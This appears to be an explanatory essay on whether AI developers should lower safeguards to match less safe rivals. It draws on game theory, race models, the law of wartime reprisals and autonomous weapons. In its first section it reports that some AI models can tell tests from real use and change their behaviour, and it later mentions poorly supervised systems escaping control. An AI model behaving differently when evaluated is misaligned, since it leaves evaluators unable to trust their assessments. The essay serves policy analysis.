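# Reciprocity and Reprisal When Rivals Deploy Less Safe AI Systems

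## What it means to match a less safe rival

A company or state that builds advanced AI matches a less safe rival when it lowers its own safeguards because the rival has deployed a system with weaker ones. These safeguards are testing before release, filters against misuse, security for the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run) and monitoring once people are using the system. Safeguards cost money, take time and sometimes drive away customers, so a developer that does without them can put pressure on its competitors to do the same.

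Suppose two companies sell models of about equal ability, and both run a filter that blocks requests for help with things like breaking into computer networks. One of them then releases a capable new model without the filter. Many customers prefer it, and most of them mean no harm. Security engineers, for instance, are tired of having legitimate questions refused. Some customers leave the second company, which must now decide whether to drop its own filter. It first needs to find out what the rival has actually done, which is harder than it sounds.

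### What "less safe" covers, and who can check

Filters are one of several layers of defense that developers use, according to the International AI Safety Report, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, which covers the review, explains that developers may train a model to refuse harmful prompts, filter its inputs and outputs after release, and add tools to track what happens next. A rival can be careless about any of these layers and careful about the rest. It may have tested less, or guarded its weights so poorly that a thief could run the model without filters. It may also let the system act with less human control. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that AI agents, which carry out tasks with greater autonomy, make it harder for people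 to step in before a failure does harm.

These risks can't be added up on a single scale. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, sort them into four kinds: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the system, failures of information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They want auditors to examine whole companies, because a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it. A company that drops its misuse filter in response to a rival's inadequate testing adds a new kind of risk to the one it complained about, rather than matching its rival.

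Any customer can discover a missing filter by asking the model a forbidden question, but most other lapses are invisible from outside. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. When developers do let outsiders in, they can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, and only at the highest could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels were not yet feasible when the proposal appeared in January 2026. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can distinguish a test from real use and change their behavior accordingly, so even an honest developer can be wrong about its product.

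So a developer that matches is often acting on a guess. It may cut its safeguards in response to a lapse that never happened, and the rival may then respond to that real cut by cutting its own. Customers are guessing too. Brundage and colleagues warn that less cautious firms can make much the same claims as careful ones at lower cost, so the market may not reward the company that keeps its filter.

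### Four ways to respond

Instead of dropping the filter, the second company could punish its rival by, for example, ending a research partnership or refusing to license its technology. States have a similar option in retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful response such as cutting off trade. These measures punish the rival without making the punisher's own product any more dangerous.

Such punishment is different from joining the race, though people often confuse the two. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) distinguish them in *Against racing to AGI*, which discusses states competing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They do not count a regime in which states threaten to sabotage one another's most advanced projects as racing, because it slows both sides down. They remain undecided about such a regime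 because it could also start a war, so punishing a rival by means other than racing is not necessarily the milder option.

The company could also keep its filter and make no threat. Keeping it without any promise that rivals will do the same is unilateral restraint. Keeping it only while rivals keep theirs, or while some other stated condition holds, is conditional restraint. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) include both strategies in a model of an AI race, calling them "Always Safe" and "Conditionally Safe". Both start with a safe move, and they look identical until the other player makes an unsafe one. An observer can therefore infer little from a company's long record of caution about what it will do when a rival defects.

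This is a reason to announce a condition in advance. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that when both sides would prefer mutual restraint, one side's credible commitment to cooperate if the other does is enough to secure the other's cooperation. A condition that the company keeps to itself cannot have this effect. If the rival does not meet the condition, the company may respond by matching it, but it could instead have said that it would respond with a lawsuit.

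### Three reasons to match

A company that drops its filter might be trying to make the rival restore its own (enforcement). It might simply want its customers back (keeping up). Or it might believe that the world will go better if it stays near the front, where it can fund safety research and governments will listen to it, and that it must accept a weaker filter now to do good later (influence).

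Only enforcement is reciprocity in the sense of a sanction, a penalty that one party imposes to change what another does. Unlike the other aims, it requires that the rival know why the filter was turned off and have reason to believe it will be turned back on once the rival restores its own. Belligerent reprisals serve the same purpose in war. They are normally unlawful acts meant to make an enemy stop its own violations, and the law of war attaches conditions to them. For AI deployment, this is an analogy, except where the AI is itself a weapon.

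A company that matches a rival to keep up succeeds if its customers return, even if the rival never restores its filter. Matching to keep influence doesn't depend on the rival's response either, but it requires a moral premise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish between nations that race from self-interest and those that race because their own victory would be much better for the world, which is a more demanding position. A company that appeals to influence has to show that it will still be the more responsible developer after giving up some of what made it so.

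The three aims can produce the same behavior. Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of people choose repeatedly between Safe development, which moved them one step forward in a race, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised their chance of a setback. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe just after their opponent had, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. The copying could be punishment, but a player trying to catch up would make the same move. The researchers turned to these patterns after their preregistered hypotheses had failed, and the setback threatened only the player who took the risk. The experiment is decent evidence that people match their rivals, but it does not show why.

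A better test of a company's motive is whether it restores its filter when the rival backs down. A company that removed the filter to enforce a standard restores it, but one that was trying to keep up with the rival may find that its customers have got used to having no filter.

### Three games, three beliefs about the world

Whether matching makes sense also depends on what each side stands to gain or lose. The tables below show these payoffs in a form used in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. In each table, the second company chooses a row and the rival chooses a column. Each cell lists the company's payoff, then the rival's. The ranking of the numbers matters more than their size.

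The prisoner's dilemma comes first, with the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to set out the case for racing:

| | Rival deploys safely | Rival deploys unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Company deploys safely** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Company deploys unsafely** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival is safe, the company gets 4 by being unsafe and 3 by being safe. If the rival is unsafe, the company gets 2 by being unsafe and 0 by being safe. Unsafe deployment gives the higher payoff in both cases, so both companies choose it and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by being safe. The table reflects the belief that a safety lead is worth little to the company that has it, that a commercial lead is worth a lot, and that even a world of unsafe systems is bearable for the firms in it.

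This table is awkward for anyone who uses it to defend matching, because it implies that the company would have dropped its filter whatever the rival did. The rival may have acted first, but in a single round that isn't why the company dropped its filter. Matching can work as enforcement here only if the two sides meet again and each can base its next move on the other's last one.

Chicken takes its name from the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Changing the payoff for mutual unsafe deployment is enough to produce it:

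| | Rival deploys safely | Rival deploys unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Company deploys safely** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Company deploys unsafely** | 4, 0 | −5, −5 |

Here the belief is that the world can absorb one unsafe system but not two. Once the rival has released its model, the company does best to keep its filter and accept the loss, since a payoff of 0 is better than −5. A threat to match might have deterred the rival beforehand, but the rival knows that carrying it out would hurt the company. The game rewards whichever side commits first. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which surveys such games, describes two stable outcomes in which one side gives way and a third in which both sides choose at random. With the numbers above, each side in the third outcome deploys unsafely one time in six, so the disaster of both deploying unsafely happens one time in 36.

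The stag hunt, also known as the trust dilemma, is about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. These are the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum end up with:

| | Rival deploys safely | Rival deploys unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Company deploys safely** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Company deploys unsafely** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this game, a company that expects its rival to stay safe prefers to stay safe too, so it drops its filter only if it believes the rival has dropped its own or is about to. Of the three games, this is the only one in which matching is a real response to the rival, because the rival's move changes what the company should do. But once both filters are off, the companies can get stuck, since each would prefer that both go back but neither gains by going back alone.

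Safe deployment is the better bet for the company if it puts the chance of a safe rival, *q*, above one third. On average, safe deployment is worth 5*q* to it and unsafe deployment 3*q* + (1 − *q*). Katzke and Futerman use payoffs with a much larger reward for mutual restraint: 10 for restraint on both sides, 2 for defecting alone, 1 when both defect and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, the threshold falls to one ninth. The worse people believe an unsafe world to be compared with a safe one, the less they need to trust each other to choose restraint.

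Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt in three steps. They cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because racing raises the risk of catastrophe. They cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain the dominance it hopes for. After these two changes, a player facing a restrained rival is indifferent between racing and restraint, and racing is still the better response to a rival that races. Restraint becomes the better response to a restrained rival only with the third step, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 on the ground that cooperation and deterrence would reduce the risks. A skeptic who doubts that rivals can cooperate will not accept this step, and without it restraint never has a higher payoff than racing.

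The facts of a case usually fit more than one payoff table. Cobben and colleagues had an AI model sort 1,612 entries from a catalog of AI risks by the games that might describe them. It judged that 604 involved real strategic interaction, and these fitted three games each on average. The model had instructions to be generous, so the average is probably too high, but the ambiguity is real. Which game applies depends largely on how great people believe the danger is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that decide whether to race toward superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability, or to pause. Each state has one threshold of feared cost above which it pauses if the other pauses, and another above which it pauses even if the other races. A state whose feared cost lies between the two thresholds matches its rival. The two states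 can also differ, and in some cases the leader pauses while the laggard races, which a symmetrical table cannot show.

### Shared hazard

Ordinary punishments mainly hurt their target. If the second company ends a research partnership, for example, the rival loses a partner and the public is no less safe. If the company instead responds by deploying a less safe system of its own, it may hurt the rival by winning back some customers, but it also raises the chance of a disaster that would harm every competitor and people who took no part in the competition.

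Economists have begun to include this shared danger in models of AI races. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race in which a catastrophe at any one laboratory destroys the stakes of all of them, yet each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it adds. With three equal laboratories, that share is one third. If one drops its safeguards to punish another, the added danger falls equally on the punisher, the offender and a third laboratory that did nothing wrong. The model leaves out harm to the public because it counts only what the laboratories stand to lose. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) likewise treat a disaster as the permanent end of both firms' profits, and they remark that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took any of society's losses into account.

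The two models differ on whether matching a rival always adds to the danger. In Gan's model, every laboratory's research adds to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the danger depends only on how far the most capable firm is ahead of safety, so a trailing firm can catch up without making things worse until it takes the lead. Both models are about the speed of development and apply to filters only by analogy, but the same question arises there. If criminals can already get what they want from the rival's unfiltered model, a second one may add little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what other available systems already make possible. But if the danger is that a poorly supervised system escapes control, each new system adds its own chance of escape, even if the rival has already deployed one.

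Matching is also a weaker sanction because the danger is shared. When the rival dropped its filter, it accepted its share of the danger from its own release. A similar share from someone else's release is unlikely to change its mind, though losing customers might.

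## The law of reprisals in war

States at war have long claimed a right to break a rule to make an enemy keep it. Over the past century they have given up most of that right by treaty, and lawyers still argue about the rest. The remaining law sets a detailed test for when a violation by one side can excuse a violation by the other.

### Reprisal, revenge and milder responses

Under the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) definition, an act is a reprisal only if it would otherwise breach the law of war and its sole aim is to end an enemy's earlier breach.

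Suppose an army is mistreating the soldiers it has captured. The other side could respond with retorsion, which means withdrawing a favor it never owed the enemy. It could also take a countermeasure, which breaches an obligation without using force, such as stopping payments it owes under a treaty. It could bomb the enemy's barracks, which needs no special justification because barracks are a legitimate target in any war. But if it attacked enemy troops with a weapon that the law of war normally forbids, it would have to justify the attack as a reprisal. The ICTY (2000), the UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, quotes this last example from a 1956 US Army manual in its Kupreškić judgment.

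A reprisal can look exactly like revenge from outside, but a state carrying out a reprisal wants the enemy to change its behavior. Most of the legal conditions test for that motive. A state has good reason to give a warning, explain what it is doing and stop when the enemy stops if it wants compliance, but no reason to do so if it wants revenge.

The word "reprisal" once also covered peacetime acts. Moir explains in *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law* that lawyers now usually call the non-forcible kind "countermeasures". *The Evolution of the Law of Belligerent Reprisals* also treats armed reprisals, in which one state uses limited force against another outside war, as a separate category. These fall under the rules on when a state may use force at all.

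### Naulilaa and the conditions for reprisal

A famous ruling on reprisals arose from a misunderstanding in colonial Africa. In 1914 Portuguese troops in Angola killed three members of a German delegation after mistranslations and other confusions, according to Quimbee's *The Naulilaa Case (Port. v. F.R.G.)*. *L'affaire Naulilaa entre le Portugal et l'Allemagne, 1914-1933* (2013) recounts that the dead were a civil servant and two officers, and that the German colonial army responded by attacking six Portuguese border forts. Germany had not first asked Portugal for redress. The Portuguese retreated northward, local people rose up and looted the region they had left, and Portugal had to send an expedition in the spring of 1915 to retake it.

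In 1928, arbitrators rejected Germany's claim of lawful reprisal because Germany had lacked sufficient cause, made no prior demand and responded out of all proportion to the incident. Germany and Portugal were not yet at war in 1914, so the case concerned an armed reprisal in peacetime, but the same three requirements apply in war.

The conditions are now part of customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and what they believe the law requires of them. Henckaerts's *Study on customary international humanitarian law* lists 161 such rules that the ICRC identified. Rule 145 subjects reprisals to "stringent conditions" without naming them, but Moir sets out seven, and courts and military lawyers have explained most of them.

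A reprisal is lawful only if the enemy has already broken the law. Otherwise it is a war crime, and it may give the other side grounds for a reprisal of its own. Military lawyers therefore add a duty to investigate. The code that Francis Lieber wrote for the Union army in the American Civil War called for "careful inquiry into the real occurrence" before any retaliation. Violations are often hard to recognize from the other side of a front line. A bombardment that kills civilians may be a crime, an honest mistake, or an attack on a military target important enough to justify the harm.

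**A state should first exhaust other means**, such as protests, demands and retorsion. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) rejected Milan Martić's reprisal defense partly because the attack did not meet this condition. Martić was president of a breakaway Serb republic in Croatia whose forces fired rockets into Zagreb on May 2 and 3, 1995, killing seven people and injuring more than 200. In a radio interview, he described the order as "a retaliation" for a Croatian offensive, according to an ICTY press release. His lawyers later argued that the attack was a lawful reprisal. In rulings that appear in the ICRC's *A. Rule 61 Decision*, the judges reasoned that even if Croatian forces had committed serious violations, the attack could not have been a last resort because peace negotiations were still going on when the rockets fell.

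The US Army's older manual recognized a narrow exception to this condition, allowing commanders to skip the milder remedies if the safety of their troops required immediate drastic action and the actual offenders were out of reach.

Martić's forces had also given no formal warning, which was enough on its own to defeat the defense. A warning gives the enemy a chance to comply before anyone else suffers. A 1976 US Air Force pamphlet advised that threatening reprisals usually works better than carrying them out.

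Only the highest level of government may authorize a reprisal. Local commanders might not know that their government is negotiating, and a reprisal exposes the whole state to retaliation. British forces, for example, need cabinet clearance. Martić was the head of his republic, so the Zagreb attack had the required approval, but that did not make it lawful because a reprisal must meet all the conditions.

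A reprisal must be proportionate, meaning that it must not be excessive compared with the violation that provoked it. This differs from the test for an ordinary attack, in which commanders weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. A reprisal need not be of the same kind as the violation, but an exact copy is easiest to defend as proportionate, even when a different response would do less damage, because nobody has to compare two kinds of harm. In 1980, while Iran was holding American diplomats hostage, a US Justice Department lawyer advised that taking Iranian diplomats hostage in return would clearly be proportionate. The lawyer thought it would be harder to justify reducing the Iranians' immunity from prosecution, a much milder step.

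**Public announcement.** The state must carry out the reprisal openly and call it one. A Norwegian court made this point in 1946 when it tried three Germans for war crimes. A secret reprisal cannot change the enemy's conduct, and it is hard to distinguish from an ordinary crime excused afterward.

**A reprisal must end once the enemy complies.** After the violations stop, it has lost its only justification. In the Kupreškić judgment, the ICTY treats this limit as part of proportionality. The limit also makes the earlier warning more effective, since an enemy that expects the punishment to continue even if it complies has less reason to do so.

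The ICTY adds that reprisals must respect "elementary considerations of humanity". This is puzzling, because every reprisal breaks some rule of the law of war, and most of those rules exist for humanitarian reasons. The judges in the Martić case took it to mean that a reprisal must respect the protection of civilians as far as possible. What is possible is open to argument, and states have mostly dealt with the problem by banning reprisals against whole groups of people.

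### How states narrowed the right

Abraham Lincoln's General Order 252, of July 31, 1863, meets many of the conditions above. Confederate forces were killing and enslaving captured Black Union soldiers. Lincoln ordered that for every Union soldier killed in violation of the laws of war, a Confederate prisoner would be executed. For every one enslaved, a prisoner would do hard labor until the Confederacy released the Union soldier and treated him as a prisoner of war. Lincoln issued the order publicly, as head of state, and named the violations it punished. For enslavement, he also stated how the Confederacy could end the punishment.

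But the people who would have died under the order were captured soldiers, who may have had no part in the crimes. They were the easiest to punish because they were already in Union hands. The first treaty ban on reprisals, in the Geneva Convention of 1929, protected prisoners of war. In 1949 states extended the ban to the wounded, the sick and the shipwrecked, to medical staff and hospitals, and to civilians in occupied territory. A 1954 convention added cultural property.

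After that, as Moir explains, a state could still direct reprisals at enemy forces, other military targets and enemy civilians living in their own country. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, banned reprisals against these civilians and against civilian property, food and water supplies, the natural environment, and dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. The article protecting civilians received 77 votes in favor and one against, from France, with 16 abstentions. The protocol now has 174 parties.

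Those parties retain very little of the right of reprisal. They may direct reprisals only at military targets, which they are free to attack anyway. The right therefore matters only if they use a normally unlawful weapon, or use a lawful weapon in an unlawful way. Even then, they may not use a weapon they have promised never to use under any circumstances, such as chemical weapons, which is Moir's example. In civil wars there is no right of reprisal, according to Rule 148 in Henckaerts's list.

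### The dispute over civilians

The United States never ratified Protocol I, and the ban on reprisals against civilians was one of its main objections. Abraham Sofaer, then legal adviser to the State Department, argued in 1987 that if the ban bound the United States, an enemy could deliberately attack American civilians, knowing that the law forbade a response in kind. He accepted that the government might choose not to retaliate, for political or humanitarian reasons. But he objected to giving up the option, because he believed the enemy's uncertainty about retaliation protected civilians on all sides. The head of the American delegation that negotiated the protocol had complained in 1978, in a statement quoted by the ICTY, that the conference had banned this response to mass attacks on civilians without "offering any workable substitute".

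The British government ratified the protocol in 1998 but kept a right of reprisal. Its reservation applies only if an enemy makes serious and deliberate attacks on civilians or on other people and things that the protocol protects. Britain may then take measures that the protocol would otherwise prohibit, but only to make the enemy stop. It may do so only after the enemy has ignored a formal warning, and the decision must come from the highest level of government. The measures must be proportionate, must not break the Geneva Conventions of 1949, and must end when the violations end. These terms closely match the customary conditions. The reservation turns an absolute ban into a conditional one, as many states had earlier done with the 1925 ban on poison gas.

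France, Germany, Italy and Egypt also made statements when they joined, but theirs are much vaguer. Germany and Italy said that they would respond to serious and systematic violations with all means that international law permits, which leaves open whether international law permits reprisals against civilians.

The ICTY set out the humanitarian objection to reprisals in the Kupreškić case. It observed that reprisals usually happen when the people responsible for a crime are unknown or out of reach, so they fall on others who may share nothing with the offenders except a nationality. Killing these people without any finding of guilt violates their most basic rights. The judges accepted that reprisals might have had some justification when states had no other way to enforce the law, but argued that courts could now prosecute war criminals instead.

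That last step was optimistic in 2000 and is not much better supported today. Moir, who also wants a ban, admits that there is no compelling evidence from recent wars that prosecutions deter. If they don't, the American complaint about the lack of a substitute still has some force. But the complaint also assumes that reprisals work, and the evidence for that is poor.

The war between Iran and Iraq from 1980 to 1988 is the main modern example of reprisals. Iraq claimed a right to attack Iranian civilians in reprisal and announced some of its attacks as reprisals beforehand. In June 1984 the UN secretary-general wrote to both presidents about the "reprisals and counter-reprisals" that were killing civilians. Nearly four years later, in March 1988, the Security Council was still condemning attacks on civilian targets, so retaliation had not stopped the violations. This is not quite a fair test,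 because several scholars whom Moir cites regard the word "reprisal" as a flimsy excuse for attacks the two governments wanted to make anyway. A properly limited reprisal might have gone better, but it is significant that the best-documented modern case went so badly.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban binds states that never accepted it. The ICTY ruled that the ban had become customary law and therefore binds everyone. The judges conceded that they could not find consistent state practice to support this and relied instead on what states appeared to believe. The British military manual calls the reasoning "unconvincing". Christopher Greenwood, a leading scholar of reprisals, pointed out that the judges didn't need the argument, because Croatia and Bosnia had both ratified the protocol.

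Moir reaches a similar conclusion to the tribunal's but argues for it more carefully. Part of the argument rests on Common Article 3, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and forbids violence against people who take no active part in hostilities "at any time and in any place whatsoever". The article was written for civil wars, but the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that it sets a minimum standard for every armed conflict. It would be odd if a state could kill foreign civilians in reprisal but not its own. Greenwood calls this a "very thin basis" for a customary rule.

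The rest of Moir's evidence is what governments have said since 1977. Egypt has told the International Court of Justice that the ban is customary law, and German military manuals have repeatedly stated it without any exception. A 2022 French manual states that civilians must never be the object of reprisals. In 2007 the United States was the only country to vote against a UN resolution that included the ban. Moir concludes that the ban is more likely than not customary law, and that only Britain and the United States have opposed it clearly and consistently. Since they objected from the start, the customary rule would not bind them.

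The count of two may be too low. When governments commented in 2022 on a proposed ban on reprisals against the environment, France denied that the ban was customary law, and Israel denied that any of the protocol's articles on reprisals were. Both were willing to see the law develop in that direction, so Moir gives their objections less weight. The objections still show that some states will support a ban as a goal while denying that it already binds them.

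### Why armies advise against reprisals

The Pentagon defends its legal right to carry out reprisals but doubts they are worth it. Moir points out that in its current manual, the Pentagon accepts that even lawful reprisals are unlikely to be effective. The 1976 Air Force pamphlet gave more detailed reasons. Reprisals can use up resources that an army needs for the fighting, with less military benefit than consistently obeying the law would bring. They turn neutral governments against the state that carries them out, and they may strengthen the enemy's will to resist. They can also leave an enemy country less able to help rebuild the area after the war.

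The pamphlet's most serious warning was that reprisals can escalate. The enemy may see the reprisal as a fresh crime and respond with a counter-reprisal, so an army should consider the enemy's ability to retaliate before it begins. The legal conditions only partly prevent this, because the enemy may still disagree about who broke the law first, even if a state investigates carefully and responds in exact proportion.

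### Duties that survive an enemy's breach

Most treaties, such as trade agreements, are bargains. If one party commits a serious breach, article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows the other to suspend or end the treaty. Under paragraph 5, however, a state may not use an enemy's breach to suspend provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect human beings, particularly those that prohibit reprisals. In the Kupreškić judgment, the ICTY based this distinction on whom the rules protect. A trade agreement protects the interests of the states that sign it, while the law of war mainly protects individuals, who do not forfeit that protection when their government breaks the law.

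Countermeasures have a similar limit. The 1996 draft on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts statements of international law, barred countermeasures that violate basic human rights. The final text of 2001 also bars the use of force and any breach of humanitarian rules against reprisals. For example, a wronged state may freeze money it owes to another government but may not torture that government's citizens to put pressure on it.

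Rule 140 in Henckaerts's list extends the idea to the law of war as a whole, so the duty to respect that law does not depend on reciprocity. The rule does not by itself abolish reprisals. The British manual of 1958 rejected the idea that an enemy's violations release a state from the laws of war, but it still allowed reprisals. These positions are consistent because, on the British view, the rules stayed in force after the enemy broke them, and a state could depart from them only temporarily, for one purpose and under strict conditions.

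A defendant who has met none of those conditions may still point to the enemy's crimes, an argument lawyers call *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". The Kupreškić case concerned the massacre of Bosnian Muslims by Croatian forces in the village of Ahmići on April 16, 1993. A defense lawyer read out a list of villages from which Muslims had allegedly driven Croats. The judges held that this could not justify the attack even if proved, according to the tribunal's summary, ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Zoran Kupreskic* (2000). Courts had rejected the same argument every time defendants tried it after the Second World War.

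The appeal judges in the Martić case applied the principle to carelessness as well as to crimes. Martić argued that Croatia had failed to take precautions that would have protected the people of Zagreb from the rockets. The judges replied that one side's failure to meet its own obligations does not reduce the other side's obligations. They also rejected a claim of self-defense, because the ban on attacking civilians applies to defenders too.

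### Unreliable autonomous weapons

Suppose a state at war sends out armed drones that choose and attack targets without further human approval. Their software often mistakes civilian trucks for military ones. The other side has held back similar drones because they make the same mistakes, but its generals now want to use them. Using them would be matching in the strict sense, and the law of reprisals applies to it directly.

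The generals would first have to show that the enemy has broken the law, and autonomy alone doesn't make a weapon unlawful. In Henckaerts's list, Rule 71 prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, and Rule 12 covers attacks with any weapon that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". Rule 17 also requires a state to take all feasible precautions when it chooses its weapons, so that it harms as few civilians as possible.

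The rockets that hit Zagreb are a useful precedent. They were unguided, and each could carry 288 small bombs. Martić's forces fired them from roughly their maximum range of 50 kilometers, at which they could miss by about 1,000 meters in any direction. On the first day, the forces aimed at the defense ministry, the presidential palace and the airport but hit only the airport, where one small bomb landed in a parking lot. The ICTY concluded that the rocket could not hit specific targets from that range and was therefore an indiscriminate weapon in a crowded city.

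By the same reasoning, using the drones might be lawful over an empty desert but unlawful over a town. Proving a violation would be harder, though, because engineers knew how far the rockets scattered at a given range, while an image-recognition system may work well in tests and fail when the weather changes or its targets use new camouflage. If a drone destroys a bus, observers may be unable to tell whether the cause was a software error, an honest human mistake about the target area or indifference to civilian life. Much of the evidence would be in the enemy's computers. A pattern of such strikes would be more convincing than a single one, especially if the enemy kept launching the drones after their failures became public. The judges made a similar point about the second day of rocket fire on Zagreb, when news reports had already shown the effects of the first.

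Even with proof of a violation, the injured state could lawfully do most of what it might want without resorting to a reprisal. It could jam the drones' signals and attack the drones, their launch sites and their control centers, which are all military targets. It could also use its own autonomous weapons, provided that it can direct them at military targets and takes the required precautions.

Dropping a safeguard that goes beyond the law is a harder case. A state may always have required an officer to approve each strike as a matter of policy. If the law doesn't require that approval, the state can drop it without claiming a reprisal. But if the officer regularly catches mistakes and there is time for the check, it may well be one of the feasible precautions that Rule 17 requires, and the enemy's behavior would then not excuse dropping it.

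The generals' actual proposal is to send faulty drones over areas where civilians live, which a party to Protocol I could not lawfully do. The protocol bans reprisal attacks on civilians, and under it an enemy's violations do not release anyone from their duties toward civilians. Arguing that the drones were meant to find soldiers would not help, since the judges in the Martić case were prepared to infer an attack on civilians from the use of an indiscriminate weapon. The same drones might be acceptable against troops far from any civilians, but if they can reliably tell soldiers from medics and the wounded, such an attack may be lawful without being justified as a reprisal.

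The United States and Britain do not accept a complete ban on reprisals against civilians, but faulty drones would be a poor choice for them too. A government cannot promise a proportionate response if it doesn't know how many people its weapon will kill by mistake. It also has to be able to stop the response when the enemy complies, which could be difficult if the drones are out of contact. Both countries also accept the 1949 bans on reprisals against wounded soldiers and medics, whom a drone is likely to attack if it cannot recognize them. A state could reduce these problems by making the drones more reliable, but then it would no longer be matching its enemy.

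American policy doesn't make safeguards depend on what an enemy does. A Pentagon directive of January 2023 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing and has senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need, and a rival's new weapon might well prompt such a request. The law of war would still apply, because a waiver changes only the Pentagon's own procedure.

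Governments have also discussed rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to work out the elements of an agreement and report to a conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. The ICRC has argued for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict. Such a ban would probably cover the drones in this example.

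A new ban would not necessarily rule out reprisals. Under the same convention, a protocol on mines and booby traps forbids their use against civilians "in all circumstances", expressly including use as a reprisal. The United States and Britain are both parties to it, despite their position on reprisals in general. If a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons lacked similar wording, a state could argue that it may still use them against enemy troops to make the enemy stop using its own.

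## Tit-for-tat and how people and AI models play it

Besides the legal question of when a state may carry out a reprisal, there is the game theorist's question of whether the prospect of one would deter an opponent. It can't in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because the game ends before anyone can respond. But AI developers release one model after another, so a company that drops its filter this spring has to consider what its rival will do in the autumn.

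### Why repetition can make restraint pay

Most work on the repeated game uses slightly different payoffs from those in the earlier table. A developer gets 5 points in a round if it alone is unsafe (the temptation, T), 3 if both are safe (the reward, R), 1 if both are unsafe (the punishment, P) and 0 if it alone is safe (the sucker's payoff, S). Its patience, δ, is how much it values a point in the next round relative to a point now. Patience is low if the developer is short of cash or the game may end soon. A developer that cares equally about present and future, but thinks each round has a 20% chance of being the last, has a δ of 0.8.

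Suppose the rival plays grim trigger, deploying safely until it sees one unsafe release and then deploying unsafely forever. A developer that stays safe earns 3 every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. One that cheats earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Staying safe is at least as good when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 0.5.

Tit-for-tat is a weaker deterrent than grim trigger because it resumes cooperation once the offender does. The developer can cheat once and get 5, return to safety and get 0 while the rival copies its cheating, and then get 3 again in each later round. Compared with two rounds of mutual safety, it gains 2 now and loses 3 a round later. Cheating once therefore brings no net gain only if δ is at least (T − R)/(R − S), or 2/3. Cheating forever brings no net gain if δ is at least 0.5, as with grim trigger. Deterring both requires δ to be at least 2/3.

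These thresholds are hard to reach if people believe that the race is nearly over. A company that sees a 40% chance that the next generation of models will decide the race cannot have a δ above 0.6. Grim trigger could still restrain that company, but tit-for-tat could not. If both sides know which round is the last, neither has a reason to be safe in it. That removes their reason to be safe in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

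Slow detection also raises the δ needed to sustain cooperation. If a lapse stays hidden for one extra round, the cheat collects the payoff of 5 twice before grim trigger begins. Cooperation then requires δ² ≥ 0.5, or δ of at least about 0.71. If the cheat can collect that payoff four times, δ must be at least about 0.84. This is a serious problem for safeguards such as testing and the security of model weights, which outsiders can rarely inspect.

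Tit-for-tat has a further weakness. Suppose both developers use it and one cheats once. If the victim retaliates, the two take turns being unsafe from then on, each earning 5 in one round and 0 in the next. If the victim overlooks the lapse, both go back to earning 3 each round. Overlooking it is worth more to the victim whenever δ is above 2/3. Developers patient enough to be deterred by tit-for-tat would therefore prefer not to retaliate when they are the victims.

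### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Entrants sent in programs, and each program played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against all the others. The first tournament had 14 entries, plus a program that moved at random, and each match lasted 200 rounds. The winner was tit-for-tat, a very short program from the psychologist Anatol Rapoport. Axelrod then circulated the results and invited new entries. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports that the second tournament drew 62 entrants, who could learn from the first, and that tit-for-tat won again.

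Tit-for-tat won because its matches produced a lot of mutual cooperation and Axelrod ranked the programs by total points rather than matches won. It can never outscore its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has. At best it ties, and at worst it finishes 5 points behind.

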